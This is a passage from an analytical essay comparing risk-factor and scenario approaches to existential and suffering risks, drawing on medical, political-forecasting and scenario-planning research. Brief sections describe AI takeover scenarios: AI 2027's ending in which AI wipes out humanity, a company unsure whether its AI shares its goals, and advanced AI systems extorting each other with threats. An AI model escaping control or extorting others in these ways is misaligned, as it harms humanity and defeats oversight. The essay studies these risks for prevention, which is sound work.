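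Vinding (2022) argues in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* that we can know how to act without knowing what will happen. His main example is chess. The number of possible games is enormous, and players can't predict how theirs will go, but they know not to give away pieces without good reason, and they know many subtler rules that help in most positions. Politicians can likewise choose a sensible campaign strategy without foreseeing how the campaign will go, and engineers can plan for trouble on a large project without knowing what will go wrong.

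Vinding accepts that these aims are much narrower than improving the future for all sentient beings. He expects uncertainty about strategy to grow as the aim becomes broader, but not as fast as uncertainty about outcomes. He observes that in many video games, the best strategies would stay much the same however large the game world was. Players would still gather resources, learn more and strengthen their position. He proposes three robust strategies for reducing suffering: building up the movement of people who work on it, promoting concern for suffering, and promoting cooperation.

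The comparison with video games is less helpful than it looks, because gathering resources and strengthening one's position is good advice for a single player but may lead to an arms race when every government follows it. Baumann counts arms races among the causes of too little prevention. A risk factor is a condition of the whole world, so it should be judged by what would happen if it changed for everyone. By that standard, the case for cooperation is stronger than the case for gathering resources. Promoting concern for suffering is also less clearly robust than Vinding suggests, if Baumann is right to worry about deliberate harm.

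Chess players can also look back over millions of finished games to see which rules helped, which people who want to shape the far future cannot do. DiGiovanni (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Cluelessness*, which summarises a longer series of his posts. He argues that we can trust our intuitions about a strategy when we understand well how it produces its effects, and when it has consistently succeeded in similar situations. He thinks neither is true of attempts to improve the universe as a whole. The record of such attempts consists largely of people discovering considerations that turn an apparently good action into a bad one, or the reverse.

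DiGiovanni's full argument concerns impartial altruists, who want the best total consequences for everyone, at any place or time. He claims that such a person may prefer one action to another on those grounds only if she has reason to expect its total consequences to be better. He thinks her understanding is too coarse to give her such a reason for any pair of actions, partly because there are possibilities she has never conceived of. She can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, so the argument doesn't imply that nothing she does matters.

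DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore unknown considerations on the grounds that they are as likely to favour an action as to count against it, because not knowing which way they point is different from knowing that they balance. When someone discovers a new possibility, it usually shifts the estimate in one direction, which would be odd if everything still undiscovered cancelled out exactly.

This seriously challenges the claim that reducing risk factors helps in scenarios nobody has listed. Reducing hostility helps with the unknown dangers that hostility makes worse, but it could also do harm in unknown ways. However, the challenge applies equally to the scenario method. If DiGiovanni is right, an altruist who stores food because of a detailed nuclear winter scenario is just as clueless about the total consequences as one who promotes peace.

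Critics doubt that the argument proves so much. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition on the EA Forum, objects that no clear line separates an understanding good enough to support a best guess from one too coarse to support it. DiGiovanni's own test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices in filling in the missing details. People will apply this test differently. Someone might think that hostility between nuclear powers is bad on almost any reasonable way of filling in the details, but that the effects of economic growth are not at all clear.

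Vinding responded to DiGiovanni in a later essay, *Reducing suffering given long term cluelessness*. He is not convinced that we are clueless, but argues that we could still act if we were. Suppose someone has 95 per cent confidence in a moral view that counts all consequences, and 5 per cent in one that counts only those she can realistically assess. If she is clueless about the total consequences, she cannot use the first view to choose between actions, so she can follow the second. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, which gives less weight to later consequences, 99 per cent of the value she can influence lies within the next 700 years.

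In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni replied that views with different limits can give opposite advice. A donation to the Humane Slaughter Association might reduce suffering for some years and then increase it, if higher meat prices eventually led to more suffering among wild animals. A donor would need a reason to stop counting effects at one date rather than another. This is a problem for Vinding's proposal, though a smaller one for risk factors whose effects have the same direction under most of the limits a donor might choose.

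### Vague advice and crowded causes

People can understand an important risk factor well and still not know what to do about it. "Reduce hostility between the great powers", for example, is too vague to serve as a plan. A doctor's general advice is more useful because she can make it specific, for instance by recommending half an hour's walk each day. In his book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Baumann follows the chapter on risk factors with chapters on moral advocacy, better politics and emerging technologies. These narrow the options, but each is still a vast field. He wrote in *Common ground for longtermists* that it isn't clear how much anyone can do to improve the political system.

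A broad risk factor can still lead to specific proposals. Althaus and Baumann started from malevolent leaders, a topic about as broad as hostility, and arrived at proposals such as personality tests that candidates for high office cannot cheat. Each factor needs this kind of work, which usually means describing how the factor leads to harm and where people could interrupt that process.

Broad factors also tend to be ones that many people would work on anyway. Diplomats and peace researchers were trying to prevent wars long before anyone wrote about existential risk. Suppose, with mostly invented numbers, that the world spends $10 billion a year on preventing great-power war and $10 million on a narrow danger, and that each doubling of spending on either removes a tenth of its risk. Suppose also that war contributes 1.7 percentage points of risk, as in Ord's guess, and the narrow danger contributes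 0.05. An extra $10 million a year would double the spending on the narrow danger and remove 0.005 points of risk. The same money spent on preventing war would remove about 0.00025 points, a twentieth as much, even though war contributes 34 times as much risk.

The result of this comparison could change if part of the broad field were neglected. Governments spend billions on diplomacy, but few groups may study how commanders interpret ambiguous radar signals. Someone who chooses a broad factor therefore still has to find the part of it where more effort would make a difference.

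Critics of *The Precipice* raised a related problem in 2022. The book offers several standards for deciding which risks matter most, such as their probability, how soon they might occur and how much they worsen other risks, but the critics could not see how to combine them. They imagined one person who puts AI first because it has the highest probability and might come without warning, and another who puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and is also a risk factor. Each can pick the standard that supports what she already believes. Lobbyists could do the same, for example to play down the danger of nuclear weapons.

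An analyst can settle part of this dispute by expressing both probabilities and risk factors as contributions to the same total risk, so they don't need separate rankings. The person who prioritises preventing nuclear war would add the risk that war poses directly to what it adds to other dangers, and compare the sum with the figure for AI. The two people would still have to agree on how much weight to give a danger that comes earlier and which risk is easier to reduce. The critics complained that Ord hardly tried to estimate how easily each risk could be reduced.

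### Cooperation between people with different priorities

Shared risk factors are also useful when people disagree about which catastrophe matters most. *Common ground for longtermists* addresses a dispute among people who want to improve the long-term future, some of whom mainly want humanity to survive and flourish while others mainly want to prevent extreme suffering. The second group may doubt the value of preventing extinction unless the future also gets better, since a longer future leaves more room for s-risks. Baumann argues that both groups should want to avoid large-scale conflict because it makes both extinction and s-risks more likely. He also expects them to agree on promoting better values, more foresight about new technologies and a political system that keeps malevolent people out of power.

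How much donors gain from cooperating depends on whether their favourite projects would harm each other. Suppose each of two donors has a favourite project that is worth 10 to her but harms the other by 4. If both fund their favourites, each ends up with 6. A donation to preventing conflict is worth 4 to each of them, so if both donate to that, each ends up with 8, and both do better by cooperating. But if the favourite projects did no harm to the other donor, each would get 10 by funding her own, which is more than the 8 she would get from the shared cause.

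Knutsson's views are some evidence that the common ground exists. He gives special moral weight to severe suffering and doubts that anything has positive value, so his values differ greatly from those of people who hope for a flourishing civilisation in space. He thinks measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that don't also increase the risk of large-scale severe suffering. Yet he too supports preventing conflict, and suggests helping victims of war in ways that make further conflicts less likely.

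People agree less about which values are better. Baumann acknowledges this, but thinks most longtermists can agree that the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters, including in the future. Knutsson discusses the philosopher John Leslie's list of ideas that might make extinction more likely, such as a belief in carrying out threats of revenge, and asks what a similar list for s-risks would contain. His suggestions include the idea that adding more and more happy lives is important even at the cost of more extreme suffering, and ideas favourable to a flourishing science-fiction civilisation. Many people who work to prevent extinction hold some version of these ideas, and would see spreading them as an improvement in values.

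## Whether risk factors can be known without observed catastrophes

Baumann's comparison with healthy living relies on doctors already knowing that exercise prevents disease. They learned this by tracking how many people fell ill among those who exercised and those who didn't. Nobody can do the same for existential catastrophes or s-risks, because none has happened. According to this objection, anyone who calls great-power war a risk factor for extinction is using a medical term without the evidence that normally supports it.

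*The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, an Alzheimer's researcher's blog post about Ord's *The Precipice*, compares existential risk with genetic research on the disease. If a genetic variant seems to accompany Alzheimer's in one group of patients, researchers can look for the same link in huge databases from other studies. Even then, the blogger would distrust a link involving a very rare variant. For existential risk, there are no events at all to check a link against.

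Observing one catastrophe wouldn't show which factors raise the risk. Suppose a great-power war raises the risk of catastrophe over a century from 1 to 2 per cent. By the usual standards of medical research, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 civilisations that had such a war and 2,300 that didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### The medical standard

Medical researchers have also used "risk factor" loosely. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) tried to fix this in *Coming to Terms With the Terms of Risk* by setting out how much evidence each term requires. A correlate requires the least and a causal risk factor the most.

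| Term | What researchers must show | Example for lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlate | It accompanies the outcome | A cough at the time of diagnosis |
| Risk factor | It accompanies the outcome and comes first | Any of the three examples below |
| Fixed marker | It is a risk factor that cannot change | Year of birth |
| Variable marker | It is a risk factor that can change, but nobody has shown that changing it changes the risk | Tobacco stains on the fingers |
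| Causal risk factor | It is a risk factor, and changing it changes the risk | Smoking |

A cough is only a correlate of lung cancer, because the cancer may have caused it. Tobacco stains on the fingers come before the cancer, but scrubbing them off wouldn't protect anyone.

Kraemer and colleagues base these definitions on what researchers have documented, not on "hypotheses, speculations, or beliefs". According to a summary by NC 4-H (2016), a youth organisation in North Carolina, researchers must define and measure the outcome, sample a population, and show that the factor came first. They must then show that the groups with and without the factor differ in risk, and that the difference is large enough to matter. Existential risk researchers can't sample a population or complete the steps that follow, because the only known civilisation is our own.

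By this standard, neither great-power war nor anything else on Ord's or Baumann's lists counts as even a correlate of existential catastrophe. But the standard concerns the evidence for a risk factor, not whether the factor has an effect. Smoking caused lung cancer long before anyone had counted the cases, and war may raise existential risk even if nobody can document it. The items on these lists are best described as hypothesised causal risk factors.

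The case for war as a risk factor is stronger for an outcome that has occurred, such as a deadly pandemic. During the First World War, crowded camps and troopships helped to spread the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people. The war began before the pandemic, and governments can sometimes avoid wars, so war could be more than a fixed marker. But there have been few great-power wars to compare with periods of peace, and medicine and travel changed greatly between those wars, so war is at most a plausible causal risk factor for pandemics.

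For malevolent leaders, the natural outcome to study is mass killing. Hitler, Mao and Stalin fit the hypothesis, but three cases chosen because of their outcome can't establish an association. Researchers would have to rate a large sample of leaders using only evidence from before they took power, and the raters couldn't know what happened later. If the malevolent leaders went on to kill more people, malevolence would qualify as a risk factor. It wouldn't be a fixed marker, because a country can change its leader even though adult personality changes little. To test whether malevolence is a cause, researchers could compare countries where such a leader died in an accident with similar countries where one survived.

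### Forecasting political instability

Political upheavals have happened often enough for researchers to test what precedes them. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied civil wars, the collapse of democracies and similar events for a task force funded by the CIA. They counted 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. An episode began in only 1.9 per cent of about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), so they borrowed a method from the study of rare diseases. For each of the 117 episodes with good enough data, they chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable at the time, then compared all four countries as they were two years before the episode began.

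Four conditions were enough to classify just over 80 per cent of both the outbreaks and the stable cases correctly. The table shows how much each condition multiplied the odds of an upheaval, which for rare events is close to how much it multiplies the probability.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
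| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Conflict in fewer | 22 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| Severe state discrimination against a minority | No such discrimination | 1.9 |

Factionalism here means that rival blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. The figure of 37 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13.5 to 101, but even the lower end is large.

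These results support the idea that one condition can be a risk factor for different kinds of disaster. Factional partial democracies were far more prone both to civil war and to the fall of their governments or institutions. But discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war without significantly affecting the odds of a change of regime.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested many factors that other researchers had proposed, including inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and dependence on oil exports. None was significant once they added it to the model. Each had a plausible theory behind it, so this result weakens the case for lists of risk factors that rest on argument. But a factor that fails this test can still matter. If inequality leads to factionalism, for example, reducing inequality might prevent wars even though measuring it doesn't improve the forecast.

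A factor can also improve a forecast without causing the outcome. Infant mortality, for example, probably reflects how poor a country is and how well its government works. A vaccination campaign could lower it without making civil war less likely, so infant mortality is a variable marker on Kraemer and colleagues' scale until someone shows that lowering it reduces the risk of civil war.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that low-level violence had influenced the classification of countries as factional in the underlying data. If so, the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of factionalism didn't change significantly. Inferring a leader's malevolence from the killings he ordered raises the same problem and would need a similar test.

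In their hardest test, Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it to rank stable countries by risk each year for a decade. Of the 21 upheavals that followed, 18 occurred in countries in the top fifth of the ranking. However, the researchers had chosen the model's four conditions using data up to 2003, so the model drew on some information that an analyst in 1994 could not have had.

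Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If they can change within a couple of decades, a risk factor inferred from twentieth-century history may no longer apply centuries from now.

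Forecasters can update their models to deal with such changes. According to slides from Parus Analytics, a forecasting firm, the task force had been using its models actively since about 2005. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Predicting that a war will continue is easier than predicting that a new one will begin, but forecasters soon learn whether they were right in both cases. Someone who estimates how much war adds to existential risk cannot check the estimate against outcomes in this way.

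### Fifty years of suicide research

Psychologists have had far more cases to study, but their risk factors have predicted suicide badly. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, Franklin, Kleiman and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. The studies followed people for nearly ten years on average and gave 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted a later outcome. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over those 50 years.

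Summarizing the work, Franklin and Ribeiro write that guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time and that no known factor does much better than 60 per cent. Another common measure is the chance that a factor ranks a random person who later had the outcome above a random person who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. *A machine-learning model to predict suicide risk in Japan* cites a meta-analysis in which known suicide risk factors scored 0.58.

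Franklin and colleagues warn that their result applies only to a narrow kind of study. Researchers had mostly tested one factor at a time, and five broad categories, such as stressful events and earlier self-harm, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the tests. Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that combining hundreds of factors would do much better, and reported about 90 per cent accuracy for some early algorithms that did this.

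That hope has mostly not come true. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and judged the algorithms no better than the older risk scales. Only 6 to 17 per cent of the people an algorithm labelled high risk went on to die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm, depending on the outcome and the type of study.

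Franklin and Ribeiro also say that the lists of suicide risk factors published by government agencies and mental health foundations come from reasoning rather than data. The lists for existential risks and s-risks also come from reasoning, and there aren't hundreds of studies that could correct them.

### Prediction and prevention

A factor that predicts individual cases poorly can still be worth reducing. Suppose that in a population of one million, half the people have a factor that doubles their risk of a rare disease, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

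| Group | People | Cases | Cases if nobody had the factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the factor | 500,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Without the factor | 500,000 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 150 | 100 |

A doctor who predicted the disease in everyone with the factor would be wrong 4,999 times out of 5,000 and would miss a third of all cases. On the scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction), the factor scores 0.58, the same as the known suicide risk factors. Yet if the factor causes the extra cases among people who have it, removing it would prevent a third of all cases.

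This result depends on how common the factor is. If only 1 per cent of people had it, removing it would prevent about 1 per cent of cases. The result also depends on the factor being a cause, which a score of 0.58 can't show.

Franklin and Ribeiro argue that a causal relationship can't be stronger than the predictive one, so the factors in existing theories must be weak causes of suicide. A factor like the one in the table does have a weak effect on one person, but it could still be responsible for many cases. A strong cause can also look weak if people react to it. If doctors closely watch the patients they think are in danger, fewer of those patients may die, and the factor that alarmed the doctors will seem unimportant. Similarly, international tension might seem harmless in the historical record because it made leaders more careful.

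Because algorithms predict poorly, Spittal and colleagues advise against using them to decide which patients get treatment. They recommend that hospitals instead look for changeable risk factors in everyone they treat for self-harm, try to reduce those factors, and provide aftercare that has been shown to work. This resembles Baumann's advice to reduce the conditions behind s-risks without predicting which one will occur, but hospitals can test whether an intervention helps patients.

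A model that predicts poorly can also be useful for deciding where to look. In the test by Goldstone and colleagues, the model flagged 251 country-years, and an upheaval followed in only 18 of them, or 7 per cent. Always predicting stability would have been right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the model. But upheavals followed only 0.3 per cent of the country-years that the model didn't flag, so a government with a small budget for mediation should start with the flagged countries.

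### Substitutes for the missing cases

Researchers can look for evidence in smaller disasters. Civil wars, famines and massacres have happened many times, and conditions that made them worse might also make an existential catastrophe worse. But a condition can have a different effect at a larger scale. When harvests fail in one country, trade saves lives because other countries can send food. If harvests failed everywhere, there would be little food to send, and people in countries that depended on imports might starve first. Atrocities are also an uncertain guide to s-risks, whose victims might be artificial minds that nobody has yet created.

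Near misses more closely resemble the catastrophe itself. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. With enough incidents like this, researchers could ask whether those during tense periods came closer to war, but they would have to know how close each one came. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, and that Ord gives a range of 10 to 50 per cent without justification.

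The record of near misses may also be biased. Historians learn of an incident only if somebody wrote it down and a government released the document. Officials probably investigate errors more thoroughly during a crisis, which would make near misses seem more common in tense periods even if they weren't. Some safeguard also worked in every near miss, so a long list of them could reflect either luck or good safeguards.

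Another option is to study an intermediate outcome, such as war, that has occurred and might lead to a catastrophe. Suppose historical data showed that some condition raised the chance of a great-power war from 20 to 30 per cent. If such a war added two percentage points to existential risk, the condition would add 0.2 points through war. The data would support only the estimated rise in the chance of war, and researchers would still have to guess how much a war would add to existential risk.

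Reducing a risk factor can make the outcome it predicts more likely. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A policy that prevents small wars might likewise make a large one more likely, for instance by leaving disputes to build up, and nobody could run a trial to find out.

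Expert judgement can take all of this evidence into account, and it can be good on questions that are soon answered. The Parus Analytics slides report that "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, did about as well as the task force's models. But the superforecasters had a record of correct and incorrect predictions, which nobody has for existential catastrophes. Experts on existential risk presumably base their opinions on smaller disasters, near misses and ideas about causes, so an analyst who counts both that evidence and the experts' opinions counts the same evidence twice.

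The Alzheimer's researcher suggests describing such risks in words instead of numbers. But in the same post, the researcher asks anyone who makes a prediction to explain what changes the risk and which factors contributed most to the estimate, which means identifying risk factors. Without past cases, that explanation has to come from an account of causes.

### Arguing from mechanisms

Good knowledge of a causal mechanism, or how one thing produces another, can replace observed cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can calculate the energy of an impact, and they have evidence of what one did to the dinosaurs. Accounts of mechanisms that involve human societies are less reliable. There were plausible accounts of how inequality and ethnic diversity cause upheavals, but neither factor improved the forecasts of Goldstone and colleagues.

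An analyst has to sketch a scenario to describe a mechanism for an existential catastrophe. Suppose she claims that tension between nuclear powers raises the risk of extinction. To explain how, she might say that officers who expect an attack are more likely to mistake a radar fault for missiles. Their leaders would then have only minutes to decide and might launch their own missiles, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests worldwide. This is a less detailed version of the U-2 story. Without such a scenario, she can claim only that tension and extinction are correlated, and she has no data to support that.

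This dependence also weakens the claim that peace would help in scenarios nobody has described. An analyst may find that hostility makes things worse in nine of the ten scenarios she can think of, and infer that it would do the same in most scenarios she hasn't thought of. That inference is sound only if her ten are a fair sample, and they may not be, because people find some kinds of catastrophe much easier to imagine than others.

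Sketching a mechanism has an advantage over judging the whole effect at once, because researchers can test some of its steps. They could show officers the same ambiguous radar signal in an exercise, tell half of them that relations with the rival had collapsed, and count how many in each group reported an attack. If the bad news led more officers to report one, tension would meet Kraemer and colleagues' standard for a causal risk factor, though only for misreading radar in an exercise. Climate scientists can model how smoke from a nuclear war would affect harvests. Whether survivors would rebuild is much harder to test, and an estimate for the whole chain can't be more reliable than the guess about that step.

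Scenario writers need risk factors in turn. To estimate how likely Moscow was to interpret the skirmish in the U-2 story as an attack, they must judge how much tension affects such decisions.

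## What detailed scenarios are for

Scenarios describe how a risk factor leads to harm, but they also have uses that a list of risk factors doesn't. Writing one can reveal that a story doesn't hold together, show where someone could change the outcome, test a plan against concrete events, and uncover risk factors that nobody had listed. None of these uses requires claiming that the scenario is probable, so the conjunction fallacy matters much less here than it does for forecasts.

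### Checking whether a story holds together

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, found a gap in one of its plans by writing it as a story. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could take over the work of its best programmers. They then noticed that neither government could rely on such an agreement without a way to check that the other was keeping it, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, they revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it. This also changed which policies they thought most urgent in the real world.

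A list of risk factors probably wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the author of a list doesn't have to put events in order, as the author of a story does. The list could include both "poor cooperation between great powers" and "no means of verifying agreements" without anyone noticing that the second has to change before the first can.

The AI Futures Project also asks, at each stage of a story, whether everyone is already doing what best serves their interests. If a government signs a treaty and then ignores an easy way to cheat, the author has to explain why. One reader objected that leaders often don't follow their country's interests, and might change policy because a rival insulted them on television. The project accepts that people sometimes act against their interests, but wants authors to explain why they do. That seems right, because a plan is weak if it works only when a rival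 overlooks an obvious advantage.

### Finding where to intervene

Baumann lists hostility between powerful groups as a risk factor, but reducing the harm it does requires knowing how it causes that harm. Researchers at CLR, including Jesse Clifton, have studied this for one possible s-risk, a conflict between advanced AI systems that control large resources. Such systems might fight a war that causes enormous suffering, or one might threaten to create suffering to extort something from another. Much of the analysis comes from game theory and from political scientists' work on why wars happen even though fighting destroys things that both sides want.

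Suppose two systems, A and B, dispute resources worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A can expect 40 from a war and B 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is at least as good for both as fighting, so they should settle.

They may fail to settle because one of them has secrets. If A has a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent, it will demand at least 75. If B doesn't know about the weapon and thinks the chances are even, it will demand at least 30, and no division satisfies both. A could tell B about the weapon, but B would suspect a bluff. They need a form of inspection that neither can fake.

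They may also fail because neither can trust the other's promises. Suppose B can inspect A perfectly and sees that A will be far stronger next year. A promises to keep the present division, but nothing will force it to, so B may attack while it still has a chance. Better inspection wouldn't help, and might start a war by confirming B's fears. The systems need a way to bind their future behaviour, such as computer code that each can check.

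However, a system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, which makes extortion easier. Baumann has proposed a separate remedy for threats, called a surrogate goal. Designers would give an AI system a strong concern for something harmless and unimportant, so that anyone trying to extort it would threaten that instead. If the threat were carried out, nobody would suffer. This works only if the surrogate is as tempting a target as the things the designers value and doesn't attract more threats than the system would otherwise have faced.

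Someone who knew only that conflict was a risk factor would have no reason to choose one of these remedies over another, and might promote one that made the outcome worse. The stories have to be right about why bargaining fails, but not about what the systems are fighting over, since the remedies would be the same. Nobody knows whether future AI systems would reason like the parties in these models.

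### Testing a plan against events

The AI Futures Project thinks many AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. One example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In the test scenario, an American company is using a powerful AI system internally to do research 50 times as fast, without knowing whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. The liability law may have kept some risky products off the market earlier, but it does not help with this dilemma.

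A supporter of liability could reply that this is the wrong scenario. If the main danger is that criminals misuse AI, courts will still exist afterwards to make the company pay, which gives it a reason to prevent the misuse. The supporter could also reply that liability might be only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, and the two sides can then argue about which future is more likely. The project also accepts that one good scenario doesn't prove that a policy is good. Still, it can be reasonable to reject a policy if its supporters have no scenario in which it works.

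The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* for officials to use in this way. It contains five narratives that combine six major uncertainties about AI in different ways. The narratives leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change. They are unsuitable for Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios because GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each narrative, and the probabilities in that list can be added only if the scenarios don't overlap.

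### Discovering factors nobody had listed

Scientists discovered the danger of nuclear winter by working through a scenario. In 1982 the journal *Ambio* gave a group of scientists a detailed description of a nuclear war, including the number and size of the bombs, and asked them to work out the consequences. Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were writing about the atmosphere, realised that the war would start enormous fires, and that the smoke could block the sunlight crops need. Their finding gave analysts a much stronger reason to treat small food reserves as a risk factor.

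This kind of discovery matters because it moves a possibility out of the row that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list for scenarios nobody has thought of. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing the row exists doesn't stop anyone from being surprised by what is in it. Analysts should therefore try to move as many possibilities as they can out of that row and examine them explicitly. Crutzen and Birks did this for nuclear winter, but they had no procedure for doing it reliably.

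### The eight stages of intuitive logics

Scenario planners have a procedure for exploring possibilities, called intuitive logics, which Derbyshire and colleagues describe as the standard one in many fields. A group might use it to study famine as follows.

1. Choose a focal issue, such as whether the world could feed itself after a global harvest failure.
2. List the driving forces that affect it, such as volcanic dust, fertiliser supplies, grain stocks, panic buying and export bans.
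3. Connect related forces into clusters, each of which leads to one outcome, such as the size of the harvest or the amount of grain that countries trade. The diagrams leave open whether the outcome goes up or down.
4. Prepare two versions of each cluster, leading to the two most extreme outcomes that the group still finds plausible. Harvests might fall by a tenth or by a third.
5. Rank the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they affect the focal issue, and keep the top two.
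6. Combine the two outcomes of one cluster with the two outcomes of the other to make a grid of four boxes.
7. Note the main features of the world in each box.
8. Write a story for each box that explains how its outcomes came about.

In this example, one of the four stories would combine a small fall in harvests with a collapse in trade. For a country that imports most of its food, that might be as dangerous as a much larger fall in harvests with trade intact. This would be a reason to work on agreements against export bans.

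The procedure has an obvious drawback, since it leaves everything outside the top two clusters in the background. The stories also can't be more extreme than the outcomes the group chose in the fourth stage. Advocates of the method ask for "plausible" outcomes at that stage because they think people who are asked about probability rely too heavily on what has happened before.

### An experiment on the word "plausible"

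Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word has this effect. They recruited 264 adults with university degrees through a website and gave them a short training session. Each person then studied two diagrams of driving forces, one for deaths from Covid-19 in England and one for house prices in the United Kingdom. One diagram was simple and the other complex. The researchers gave them the current figures (2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244) and asked for a high and a low figure for a date some months ahead. They asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "probable" ones. The table shows the average gap between the high and low figures.

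| Subject and diagram | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid deaths, simple | 39,935 | 4,032 | 5,123 |
| Covid deaths, complex | 10,120 | 10,739 | 5,172 |
| House price, simple | £174,251 | £100,123 | £66,413 |
| House price, complex | £212,619 | £82,857 | £85,378 |

For house prices, the gap was about twice as wide with "surprising" as with "plausible". That difference was 0.66 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect, and the difference between "surprising" and "probable" was 0.85. For Covid deaths, the differences were smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33.

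"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar answers. They differed by 0.19 standard deviations for Covid deaths, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.27 for house prices, which was significant only on a one-sided test (one that looks only for a difference in the predicted direction). The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for Covid deaths would also have missed the usual significance threshold on the stricter two-sided test.

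The Covid result is also weak because the figure of 39,935 has a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few people must have given enormous answers. Among those who saw the complex diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower gap than "plausible". The house price result is much more convincing.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that scenarios widen people's thinking because asking about plausibility frees them from thinking about probability. Adding causes and links to the diagrams didn't reliably widen the estimates either. But the participants worked alone on a single stage for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise can occupy a group of experts for several days. Discussion might widen the experts' thinking in ways this experiment couldn't detect.

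Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking for surprising outcomes in the fourth stage, which would take almost no extra effort. They didn't check whether the wider ranges were more accurate, and a range can be too wide to be useful. But for someone preparing for catastrophes, a range that is too narrow is probably worse.

### A single path in detail

Whereas intuitive logics produces several contrasting stories, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, AI Futures Project, April 2025) follows one path in great detail before splitting into two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research. During 2027 its systems progress from automating all programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI wipes out humanity. The other ending, in which the company slows down,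 is more hopeful.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They wanted to be concrete and quantitative because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. So the authors accept the conjunction rule, by which added detail makes a scenario less probable, and think the detail is worth that loss.

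### Grading the predictions

Detail is useful partly because people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The table gives some of the results.

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| AI solves 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
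| An AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The project expressed each numerical result as a pace, where 100 per cent meant that progress was as fast as in the story. The overall pace was about 65 per cent. The project judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but admitted that some were easy because they were already true in April 2025.

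The overall figure depends on choices the project made afterwards. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category to stop them dominating. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent. An error in a graph also left two versions of the prediction about the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the project's model.

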